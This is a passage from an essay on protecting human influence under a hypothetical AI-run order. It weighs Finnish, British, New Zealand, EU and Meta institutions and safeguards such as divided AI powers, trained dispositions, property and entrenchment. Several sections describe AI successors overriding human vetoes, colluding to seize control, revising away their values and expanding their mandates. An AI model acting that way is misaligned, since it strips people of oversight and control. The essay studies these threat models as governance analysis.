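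*Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) describes the result as close to a pure voice institution. In the early years, representatives most often sat with the management team, and fewer than 2 per cent of those arrangements gave them a vote. In a 2020 survey of 111 representatives, fewer than 5 per cent thought they could affect strategic decisions. One told the researchers that "everything comes already decided".

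Harju and colleagues compared firms just above and below the 150-employee line, before and after 1991. Output per worker rose by about 7 per cent in the firms the law covered. The share of workers who lost their jobs involuntarily each year fell by about 2 percentage points, or 14 per cent. Wages may have risen slightly. Workers quit about as often as before and took about as much sick leave.

Having a voice but no vote seems to have saved jobs during a severe recession. Representatives said avoiding layoffs was one of their main goals, and the researchers suggest that better information helped managers and workers find alternatives. That would be a substantial benefit to the workers, even if republican theorists might still consider them unfree.

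But the employers had little reason to resist. Their profit margins did not fall, and they did not keep their workforces below 150 to escape the law. The farmers on the river most need to be heard when the council would lose something by listening. Finnish workers also had much more than a voice, since collective agreements covered about 95 per cent of them and unions could call strikes. A manager who ignored the representative in the meeting might later have to deal with the union.

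Harju and colleagues also report survey results that seem to conflict. In 2013, Finnish worker representatives gave some of the lowest ratings in Europe for their influence over their firm's latest major decision. In 2015, ordinary Finnish workers rated their own say at work higher than workers in any of 34 other countries did. People may care more about everyday influence over their own tasks than about a seat in a meeting. People can also feel well heard while having little effect on the largest decisions, and surveys of this sort can't distinguish the two.

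### Declarations that British governments may ignore

Under the Human Rights Act 1998, the higher courts in the United Kingdom can declare that an Act of Parliament is incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. The Act stays in force after the declaration, and officials can keep applying it, even to the person who won the case, until Parliament or a minister changes the law.

By the early 2020s, the Ministry of Justice had counted more than forty of these declarations. Higher courts had overturned about ten of them on appeal. Although the declarations have no legal force, the government or Parliament had changed the law in most of the other cases, sometimes before the court ruled.

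The best-known declaration concerned foreign terrorism suspects whom the government was holding without trial. In December 2004 the law lords, then the country's highest court, declared the detention power incompatible with the Convention. The ruling freed nobody, and most of the men stayed in detention until March 2005, when Parliament replaced the power with "control orders", which could apply to British citizens too. This answered the court's objection, but the orders still restricted suspects' movements.

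British prisoners won in court but could not make Parliament give them the vote. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's blanket ban on voting by convicted prisoners broke the European Convention on Human Rights, and in 2007 a Scottish court declared the ban incompatible with the Convention. MPs voted by 234 to 22 in 2011 to keep it. The government later let a few prisoners on temporary release vote, without changing the Act that contains the ban, and in 2018 the European body that supervises the court's judgments accepted this.

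Ministers usually comply, partly because someone who has won a declaration can take the case to Strasbourg and will probably win there too, and a treaty binds Britain to obey that court. Many ministers and officials also think that a government should respect its courts, and ignoring them looks bad. But prisoners, who most needed the declaration, were also the people voters cared about least, so few MPs expected to lose votes by disappointing them. For years neither court could make MPs change their minds.

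### The Waitangi Tribunal

New Zealand created the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975 to hear Māori claims that the Crown had broken the Treaty of Waitangi. Since 1985 the Tribunal has been able to consider events as far back as 1840. It can order the return of certain former state land and Crown forest land, but it has almost never used that power. Otherwise it investigates, publishes its findings and makes recommendations, which the government may reject.

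One of its early reports, in 1983, found that waste was damaging the fishing reefs of the Te Āti Awa people and recommended that the government abandon a planned outfall from a synthetic fuel plant. The government refused at first, then gave way after a public outcry. Later reports helped to make Māori an official language and laid much of the groundwork for negotiated settlements worth more than NZ$2 billion.

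The government has also gone ahead over the Tribunal's objections. The Tribunal criticised the government's foreshore and seabed policy in March 2004, and Parliament passed the law that November. Māori voters had more success through the reserved electorates and the coalition politics that followed. In February 2024, the Tribunal was about to hold an urgent hearing on the abolition of the Māori Health Authority. Ministers introduced the bill two days earlier, and the hearing could not go ahead because the Tribunal's founding Act bars it from inquiring into a bill already before Parliament. Under the same rule, a council that makes decisions in seconds could prevent every such hearing.

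Later that year the Tribunal called on the government to abandon a bill that would have redefined the principles of the Treaty. Ministers introduced it anyway. Tens of thousands of people marched to Parliament, most of the more than 300,000 public submissions opposed the bill, and in April 2025 MPs voted it down by 112 to 11. The Tribunal's report gave opponents arguments and some authority. But the largest governing party had already said it would not support the bill all the way into law, so the report and the march do not fully explain the defeat.

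The Tribunal seems to work best by giving reasons to act to people who have some power of their own. It can establish what happened and give official standing to a grievance, which voters, coalition partners and courts may then act on. The farmers could benefit from a similar tribunal only if somebody who mattered to the council read its reports.

### The yellow card

National parliaments in the European Union have a right to object to draft EU laws. Each parliament has two votes, and has eight weeks to argue that a draft breaches subsidiarity by taking over a job that member states could do well enough themselves. If objections reach a third of all the votes (a quarter for some police and justice matters), this is called a yellow card, and the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, must review its proposal. The Commission may keep, change or withdraw the proposal, but must give reasons.

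Parliaments reached the threshold three times in the first 15 years:

| Proposal | Year of the card | What the Commission did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monti II, on the right to strike | 2012 | Withdrew it | No law |
| European Public Prosecutor's Office | 2013 | Kept it | Twenty member states went ahead in 2017 |
| New rules for workers posted abroad | 2016 | Kept it | Law passed in 2018 |

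The withdrawal of Monti II was less of a success for voice than it appears. Twelve parliamentary chambers objected, with 19 of the 54 votes, but the European Commission denied that the proposal breached subsidiarity. It withdrew the proposal because it did not expect enough support in the European Parliament and among member governments. The governments would have had to agree unanimously, so any one of them could have blocked it. The chambers' objections were a good sign that a government would do so, but the chambers had no veto themselves.

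When the Commission didn't need unanimity, it explained to the parliaments why it disagreed and went ahead. It followed the rule in all three cases, because the rule required only that it conduct a review and give reasons. A duty to reconsider is therefore easy to obey, and the council on the river could reconsider the diversion thoroughly in under a second.

### A board that Meta pays for

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up its Oversight Board to review decisions about what people may post. The Board began taking cases in 2020. Meta wrote the Board's charter and helped choose its first members. It funds the Board through a trust, which received 130 million dollars at the start so that Meta could not simply stop the members' pay. Meta has promised to obey the Board's rulings on individual posts unless that would break the law. It must reply to the Board's policy recommendations,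 but it may reject them.

Meta has generally carried out the Oversight Board's rulings on posts. By the Board's own count, Meta has also implemented or started work on about three-quarters of roughly 300 recommendations. That figure is hard to interpret because it counts small changes alongside large ones, and because a board that wants to be effective has a reason to recommend what the company is likely to accept.

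In 2023 Meta's Oversight Board told the company to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. It also called for a six-month suspension of his accounts. Meta removed the video, as the rules required, but did not suspend the accounts. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and announced an end to its fact-checking programme in the United States. Three months later the Board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily. The Board could judge posts under the new rules but had no power to stop Meta from changing the rules.

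The Board is probably the closest of these institutions to what a well-meaning council of AI successors would offer. Meta, the stronger party, created it voluntarily, defined its powers and funds it. The Board seems to have improved some decisions and forced Meta to explain others. Meta listens partly to protect its reputation and perhaps to discourage governments from regulating it more strictly. An AI-run order would have no government that could impose stricter regulation instead.

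### Why the powerful listened

Some of these motives would survive in an AI-run order better than others.

| Why the stronger party listened | Clearest example | Between AI successors and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Listening was useful to it | Finnish employers | Likely at first, less so as the council learned to predict what humans would say |
| It felt shame or wanted approval | Dividers in Stockholm | Only if its makers gave it something similar and it kept it |
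| It cared about its reputation | Meta | Possible, though it might care only about other AI successors' opinions |
| A treaty or higher court stood behind the objection | British ministers | Only if other AI successors upheld the law |
| It needed somebody else's votes | The Commission over Monti II | Only if AI blocs disagreed and some took the humans' side |
| Voters could remove it | New Zealand governments | No, because humans would not elect the AI successors |

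The motives near the bottom of the table worked even when the stronger party disliked the result, but humans would lose them or hold them only through AI allies. The motives near the top are easier to imagine in a friendly council, but they failed whenever the stronger party had to give up too much to listen. Shame falls in between. It led some dividers to share money they would otherwise have kept, but a fifth of dividers still kept everything.

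Officials also followed the rules more reliably than they followed the advice. The Commission carried out its reviews, Meta sent its replies and British ministers laid their remedies before Parliament. If the farmers could expect the council to do only what its rules literally required, they should get as much as possible written into those rules. A required minimum summer flow would then help them more than any number of hearings. Even that is a guess about AI successors, because the evidence comes from people who had something to fear from openly breaking their own rules.

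### What roughly equal humans cannot show

Except for the language models, which had only imaginary money to give away, the powerful parties in these cases were all people or human organisations. None of the evidence shows that AI successors would listen to humans for the same reasons, or at all.

The laboratory results may not generalise. The experimenters removed every means of retaliation, but they could not remove what the dividers had learned elsewhere. Yamamori and colleagues suggest that their students applied habits from ordinary life, where ignoring a reasonable request often has consequences, so the students may have been responding to past enforcement. A language model trained on human writing might pick up the same habits, which could explain why so many models split imaginary money equally. Nobody knows whether the habits would last in a system that had held power for fifty years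 and had never faced consequences for ignoring anyone.

The weaker side could also usually tell whether the stronger side had ignored it. The recipient in Stockholm could count the banknotes, and British prisoners knew that they still had no vote. A superintelligent ruler, as Rost points out, would understand people far better than they understood it. The farmers might receive a polite and detailed reply to every objection without knowing whether any objection had changed the plan.

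The failures are a somewhat better guide than the successes. Ministers acted before the Waitangi Tribunal could, and Meta rewrote the rules without its Board's consent. Neither needed superior intelligence to do so. AI successors could do both more easily, so the farmers should ask for protection against both tactics from the start. The successes are harder to apply to AI successors because elections, unions or foreign courts backed so many of them. AI successors might turn out to be more conscientious than any minister, but that would depend on their character, which studies of Finnish managers or Swedish students can't predict.

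## What could stand behind a human voice in place of force?

Rulers have often listened to their subjects because they needed them. Charles I of England governed for eleven years without a parliament, then called one in 1640 because he had to pay for a war with the Scots. The members wanted to discuss their grievances first. He sent them home after three weeks, but had to call a new parliament in November. The plebeians who walked out of Rome got their tribunes because the city could hardly fight without plebeian soldiers. Around 1900, when Sweden was bringing in general conscription, campaigners for the vote there used the slogan "one man, one vote, one rifle".

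Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could end the need for human workers, taxpayers and soldiers without anyone seizing power. People steer economies and states deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because every economy and state so far has depended on their work, taxes and military service. Kulveit and colleagues think AI would weaken both kinds of influence as it replaced human labour and judgement. They draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly's work on how war and taxation shaped European states. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would lose little if its citizens stopped working. If machines made up its security forces, it would have no soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

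People who lose influence in one area can usually fall back on another, as when voters demand a law against a company they can't avoid buying from. Kulveit and colleagues expect this fallback to fail too, because economic power shapes politics and culture, and AI would be replacing people in all of these areas at once.

Their comparison is with rentier states, which live on income from oil or some other resource instead of their people's work. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, makes the same comparison but exaggerates when it claims that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments spend heavily on their citizens, who generally have an income but little say in how they are ruled. That makes them a better match for the people on the river, who are also fairly comfortable and can't dismiss their rulers. A strike by the farmers wouldn't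 hurt the council, because it doesn't eat the vegetables they grow.

### Would people let it happen?

80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* recommends that more people work on this risk, but acknowledges disagreement about how serious it is. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios assume feedback only makes things worse and people mostly look on. New technology has often met organised resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for rules on AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. He also thinks that Europe, China and the United States differ too much for all three to lose control in the same way.

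This is a good reason to doubt that the change would be smooth, but a weaker reason to think that people would keep their power over their rulers. The screenwriters had leverage because the studios still needed scripts from them, and Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. People also have to notice a loss before they can resist it. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that AI might gradually change what people want by changing their culture, in which case they might never feel they had lost anything.

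*Also very rough response*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, disputes the word "gradual" using the history of the British monarchy. In its account, kings lost power through revolts, and after Louis XVI was beheaded in France, later British kings gave up the rest without a fight. The comment concludes that AI would similarly overthrow some countries by force and that the others would surrender, which is much closer to an ordinary takeover. The history is loose, since Parliament taxed the American colonies. But the royal family kept its castle and its title, so people who surrender early may get favorable terms.

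Terms that preserve a human voice might still leave people with as little real power as a modern constitutional monarch. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people stay numerous and prosperous and keep their formal authority but lose their effective influence. It counts the loss as permanent if people have no realistic way to regain that influence.

The objections mostly concern how humans would lose their leverage, and on the river they have already lost it. Anything that replaces it should still restrain the council if the council stopped wishing the farmers well, a test that a strike passes easily.

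### Several AI powers

AI systems could hold the offices in a mixed constitution, which is an old idea. Suppose three AI authorities divide the work of government. The council runs the sluices, a separate court interprets the constitution, and a grid authority supplies electricity. If the council opened the sluices over a valid human veto, the court would rule against it and the grid authority would cut power to the council's pumps.

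Rost analyses a single superintelligent ruler because that is the simplest case, but he concludes that any workable proposal would probably need several AI systems that check one another. He suggests giving them different objectives.

The arrangement passes the test with respect to the council, because the farmers no longer need the council's goodwill. But they still need the grid authority to act, and it may have no reason to. Human rivals for power have often sought support from ordinary people, who could offer them money or soldiers. Bales thinks humans might ally with some AI systems against others, though he says much depends on whether humans have anything to offer and whether AI systems can cooperate better with one another than with humans. He also imagines a coalition of AI systems signing a binding contract to seize control and use it for every member's goals. The council might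 need to offer the grid authority only a tenth of the river to win it over.

Giving the grid authority a stake of its own would be safer. If it ran a hydroelectric station downstream of the farms, it would lose electricity whenever the council took water upstream of them. It would then defend the river even if it cared nothing for the farmers. James Madison wanted the American constitution to work in a similar way, with the ambition of one set of officials counteracting the ambition of another. But the authority would have a stake only in the water, so it wouldn't object if the council moved the farmers to another valley, and it might lose interest in the river once it had a better source of power.

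The AI powers, like voting blocs with similar training, might also fail together because they think alike. Suppose each of the three authorities has a 10 per cent chance, over a century, of ceasing to care about the constitution. If these chances are independent and any one authority can stop a breach, the farmers lose their protection in 0.1 per cent of cases. If stopping a breach takes two authorities, they lose it in 2.8 per cent. But if a flaw in the authorities' shared training also has a 5 per cent chance of affecting all of them, the risk can't fall below 5 per cent, however many authorities there are. Having different developers would therefore matter more than having different offices.

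Powers that are different enough to check each other may also fight, and people living between them could suffer badly even if neither side wanted to hurt them.

### Trained dispositions

AI developers already write down the character they want their systems to have. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models. In it, Anthropic asks the models to give very high priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI during the current period. They may still object openly and refuse to take part in what they think is wrong.

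Anthropic also discusses the loss of leverage that worries Kulveit and colleagues. People who seized power illegitimately used to need soldiers, officials and many others to cooperate, but AI could do that work instead. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to refuse to help with such seizures of power, even if Anthropic asks, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or other checks still apply to that power, and whether they are acting openly.

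OpenAI revised its Model Spec several times during 2025. In this document, the company commits to keeping humanity in control of how people use AI and how AI's behaviour is shaped. It also tells its models not to adopt goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown or accumulating resources.

Both companies were writing for AI that works for people. Anthropic describes granting AI systems irrevocable forms of high-stakes power as a much further step, and wants to avoid taking it now. A council of AI successors descended from such models might still inherit their reluctance to override people. It would then be unwilling to open the sluices over the farmers' veto, much as a decent official would be.

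But the word "legitimate" could work against the farmers. If human voters had handed power to the AI successors in a fair referendum, the council would be the legitimate government. A farmer who broke into the pumping station to save her crop would look like the person trying to seize control. An AI trained to protect lawful authority from usurpers might defend the council against her.

Dispositions fail the goodwill test almost by definition, because they are the goodwill. Sparrow's doubts about machines with fixed motives apply here too. Rost makes a similar point about AI that accepts correction. If it could overcome its limits but accepts them because it values them, then somebody has already solved the problem of giving it the right values. He leaves open the possibility that a capable AI would work out for itself that it governs better when people trust it. That would give the council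 a reason to obey a veto, but only while the farmers' trust was useful.

Rost's historical parallel is the Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency for up to six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus took the post, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost thinks the office worked because a dictator was not much more capable than other Romans, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have suffered if he hadn't. Cincinnatus may have been admirable, but these conditions also constrained him, whereas the council would have only its character to rely on.

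The disposition would also have to last. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar treat a sense of justice as a capacity that a person exercises over a complete life, so a few minutes of good behaviour would not show that an AI had one. AI successors would presumably keep revising themselves and designing their replacements, so each generation would have to want the next to respect human vetoes, including irritating ones.

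Humans could at least help to choose the AI successors' dispositions beforehand. Rost cites research in which a constitution deliberated on by members of the public guided an AI's behaviour as effectively as one written by experts. This would give people some part in shaping the successors, but only once.

### Contracts and property

Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, want to make peace profitable. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. They have in mind a time when humans can still shut AI systems down and AI systems can harm humans, so that each side fears the other will strike first. Some invented numbers show the problem:

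| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | Humans 3, AI 3 | Humans 0, AI 5 |
| Humans attack | Humans 5, AI 0 | Humans 1, AI 1 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1. Now suppose peace also lets them trade, and trade is worth 4 to each. Each side then gets 7 from peace, and neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner. Each would still attack if it expected an attack, so they also need to trust each other. Salib and Goldstein think they could build that trust through many small deals that the law would enforce for both sides.

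On the river the humans can't attack, which leaves only the top row. The council gets 3 plus the value of trade if it keeps the peace, and 5 if it takes what it wants. The farmers are safe as long as trading with them is worth more than 2 to the council. Trade passes the goodwill test, because a council that disliked farmers would still prefer to trade. But it gives no protection once its value falls to 1.

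Economists have a reason to think trade between humans and AIs would never become worthless. Suppose an AI system can inspect 100 ditches or write 1,000 forecasts in a day, while a farmer can inspect 5 ditches or write one forecast. The AI gives up 10 forecasts for every ditch it inspects, while the farmer gives up only a fifth of a forecast. If the AI gives the farmer anything between those two amounts for each ditch she inspects, both gain, even though the AI is better at both tasks.

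The argument assumes that each side keeps what it has. If the water that supports the farmer's household could cool equipment that inspects 50 ditches a day, the council would gain more by taking the water than by buying 5 inspections. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) expect that superintelligent machines could replace almost all human labour, except where buyers want something made by a human. That exception would help the farmer only if AI successors preferred human work on ditches, which would be surprising.

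Bales points out that using force against humans is risky while they can retaliate, so trade may be a better way to get what they have. Far more capable AI systems would have little to fear from humans and little to gain from their work. Such systems would have less reason to control humans, but also one fewer reason to avoid harming them.

Rights to the river would be a better asset for the farmers than their labour, because they could lease some of the flow to the council and live on the rent even if nobody wanted their work. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owning capital would keep people in power, and owners do depend on others to respect their property rights. One reply is that AI successors would need secure property to trade with one another. If the council took the river, other AI owners might wonder whether their property would be taken too.

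If human property were seized, AI owners might not wonder for long whether theirs was safe. The United States had well-developed property law while settlers took land from its native peoples. In 1823 its Supreme Court ruled that those peoples had a right to occupy their land but could not sell it to private buyers. This made settlers' titles no less secure, because everybody could see that the rule applied only to native peoples. AI owners could just as easily see that a rule denying property rights to humans didn't apply to them.

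The legal form of ownership matters too. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, contrast corporations, which the state creates and may dissolve, with natural persons such as humans, whose basic rights the state recognises and may not revoke. The farmers would therefore do better to hold the water rights in their own names than through a company on the council's register. But Alexander and Simon add that a state can block people's access to their rights by refusing to recognise them. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses corporations that AI systems run for human owners. It answers the worry that these would speed up human disempowerment partly by saying that the profits of automation have to go somewhere. It expects the safeguards against other kinds of disempowerment to be political. Property therefore can't replace the political protection the farmers are looking for.

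### Leaving

The economist Albert Hirschman observed in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people unhappy with an organisation can complain or leave. Robert S. Taylor's *Exit Left* (2017) makes leaving central to republican theory. A worker who can easily find another job doesn't have to please her boss, and a wife who can afford to divorce doesn't have to please her husband. Taylor wants governments to make leaving affordable, since the right to leave is of little use to people who can't afford to.

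The farmers would need transport, savings and land outside the AI-run order, and some way to keep the AI successors out of that land. If the council could extend its rule there whenever it liked, the settlers would still live by its permission. In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), James C. Scott describes how people in the hills of South-East Asia stayed beyond the reach of lowland kingdoms for centuries, partly because armies and tax collectors struggled with the terrain. Roads and aircraft had largely ended this by the later twentieth century, and it is hard to think of terrain that would keep out AI successors.

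So exit fails the test too, unless another power guards the territory or nobody else wants it. Land with poor soil, no useful minerals and too little water to cool machines might be the safest choice for the farmers, but it would be hard to farm.

Leaving puts pressure on rulers only if they need the people who leave. East Germany built a wall because it was losing its workers. But a council that wanted to divert a river might offer to pay the farmers who use it to move away. The farmers most willing to oppose the diversion might also leave first, which would weaken the opposition among those who stayed.

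Even so, an independent settlement would help those who stayed by giving them a second valley to compare with their own. It would also keep some people in the habit of running their own affairs, and keep them safe if everything went wrong on the river.

### Settling the terms beforehand

Humans have the most to bargain with before they hand over power. *Position* argues that governments should pass a tax on AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. Norway offers some encouragement, because it was already a long-established democracy when it struck oil in the North Sea in 1969, and its citizens have kept control of their government despite the oil money. Having democracy first probably helped, though one rich and well-run country proves little.

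The obvious method is a constitution with clauses that later governments can't change. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 puts human dignity and certain democratic principles beyond amendment. German courts enforce those clauses and the public supports them. After a handover, somebody other than the council would have to enforce and support the humans' charter.

Humans could do more by deciding before the handover who will control which institutions and resources. They could have different developers build the court and the grid authority, put the hydroelectric station under the grid authority, and divide the water rights among the farmers. These arrangements would still exist if the council later changed its mind about humans. The council would then have to take the station from another AI power instead of just changing a written rule.

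They would also have to guard against gradually losing the rest. Rost describes three ways an AI authority could outgrow a limited mandate. Legislatures might give it more tasks because it did the first ones well, it might exceed its mandate in an emergency and get approval afterwards, or the limits of its mandate might be unclear. On the river, the council might begin by measuring the flow, take over the pumps during a flood, and then point out that managing the pumps well requires managing the sluices too. To address these problems, Rost proposes, respectively, a constitution that is hard to change, emergency rules written in advance, and an independent body to settle disputes about the mandate's limits.

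Permanent rules can lock in terrible mistakes. Until 1808 the United States Constitution barred any amendment that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. In March 1861 Congress approved an amendment meant to stop the federal government from ever abolishing slavery in the states. A few states ratified it, but the Civil War intervened and it never took effect. People drafting a charter in a hurry could make mistakes almost as bad. They might forbid AI persons to own anything, or fix the summer flow at a level that a changing climate made impossible.

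Thomas Jefferson thought that no generation had the right to bind the next, and suggested that every law should lapse after 19 years. That would be risky for the farmers, who would have to renegotiate their basic protections from a far weaker position. It would be better to require both humans and AI successors to approve any amendment to the charter, but the council could talk the farmers into agreeing. The charter might therefore require humans to approve any reduction in their own rights twice, in votes at least a year apart, so that the effect of any one conversation had time to fade. The council could keep arguing between votes, though, and *Memetic Capture* suggests that slow changes in culture would not wear off.

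### Which safeguards fit together?

| Safeguard | What it protects against | What it depends on | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several AI powers | One power that breaks the rules | A rival with its own reason to intervene | The powers make a deal or share a flaw |
| Trained dispositions | Abuses that nobody else would notice or stop | AI successors keeping the character their makers gave them | They revise themselves, or decide that the humans are the usurpers |
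| Contracts and property | An indifferent ruler that wants something humans have | Buying from humans being better than taking from them | Human goods lose their value, or human owners stop counting |
| Exit | Bad treatment at home | Land that AI successors can't enter or don't want | They want it after all, or only a few people can leave |
| Entrenchment | Slow erosion and later changes of mind | Somebody who upholds the terms after the handover | Nobody does, or the terms preserve a mistake |

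Divided power and trained dispositions are the best combination. A rival AI power can stop the council but may have no reason to help humans, and a disposition to respect human rights would give it one. That disposition might fail in any one system, but if power is divided, a single failure need not be fatal. The combination works only if the systems' characters come from different sources, because three authorities with the same excellent training could still go wrong in the same way.

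Entrenchment has to come first, because humans can divide AI powers or choose their dispositions only while humans are still in charge. Both measures also support entrenchment by providing someone to uphold the charter.

Trade and divided power may work against each other. Bales cites research which found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, while trade with many others can make it more likely, because each country then depends less on any one partner. If the council could buy water from several AI powers, it would lose less by quarrelling with the farmers. A single AI ruler would have more reason to keep them as suppliers, but nobody could stop it if it decided to take the river anyway.

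Property and exit modestly reinforce each other. Rent from the water could pay for a settlement elsewhere, and the farmers could bargain harder over the rent if they had somewhere to go. Neither helps them much once the council stops paying.

Suppose the farmers obtained all of this before the handover, and the council later opened the sluices over their veto. They would take the council to the court, which a different developer had built. If the court upheld the veto, the grid authority would have reason to cut power to the pumps, both because of its training and because its own station was losing water. The council would foresee this and probably start by offering the grid authority another source of electricity, so the farmers should insist that the charter make any such deal public before it takes effect.
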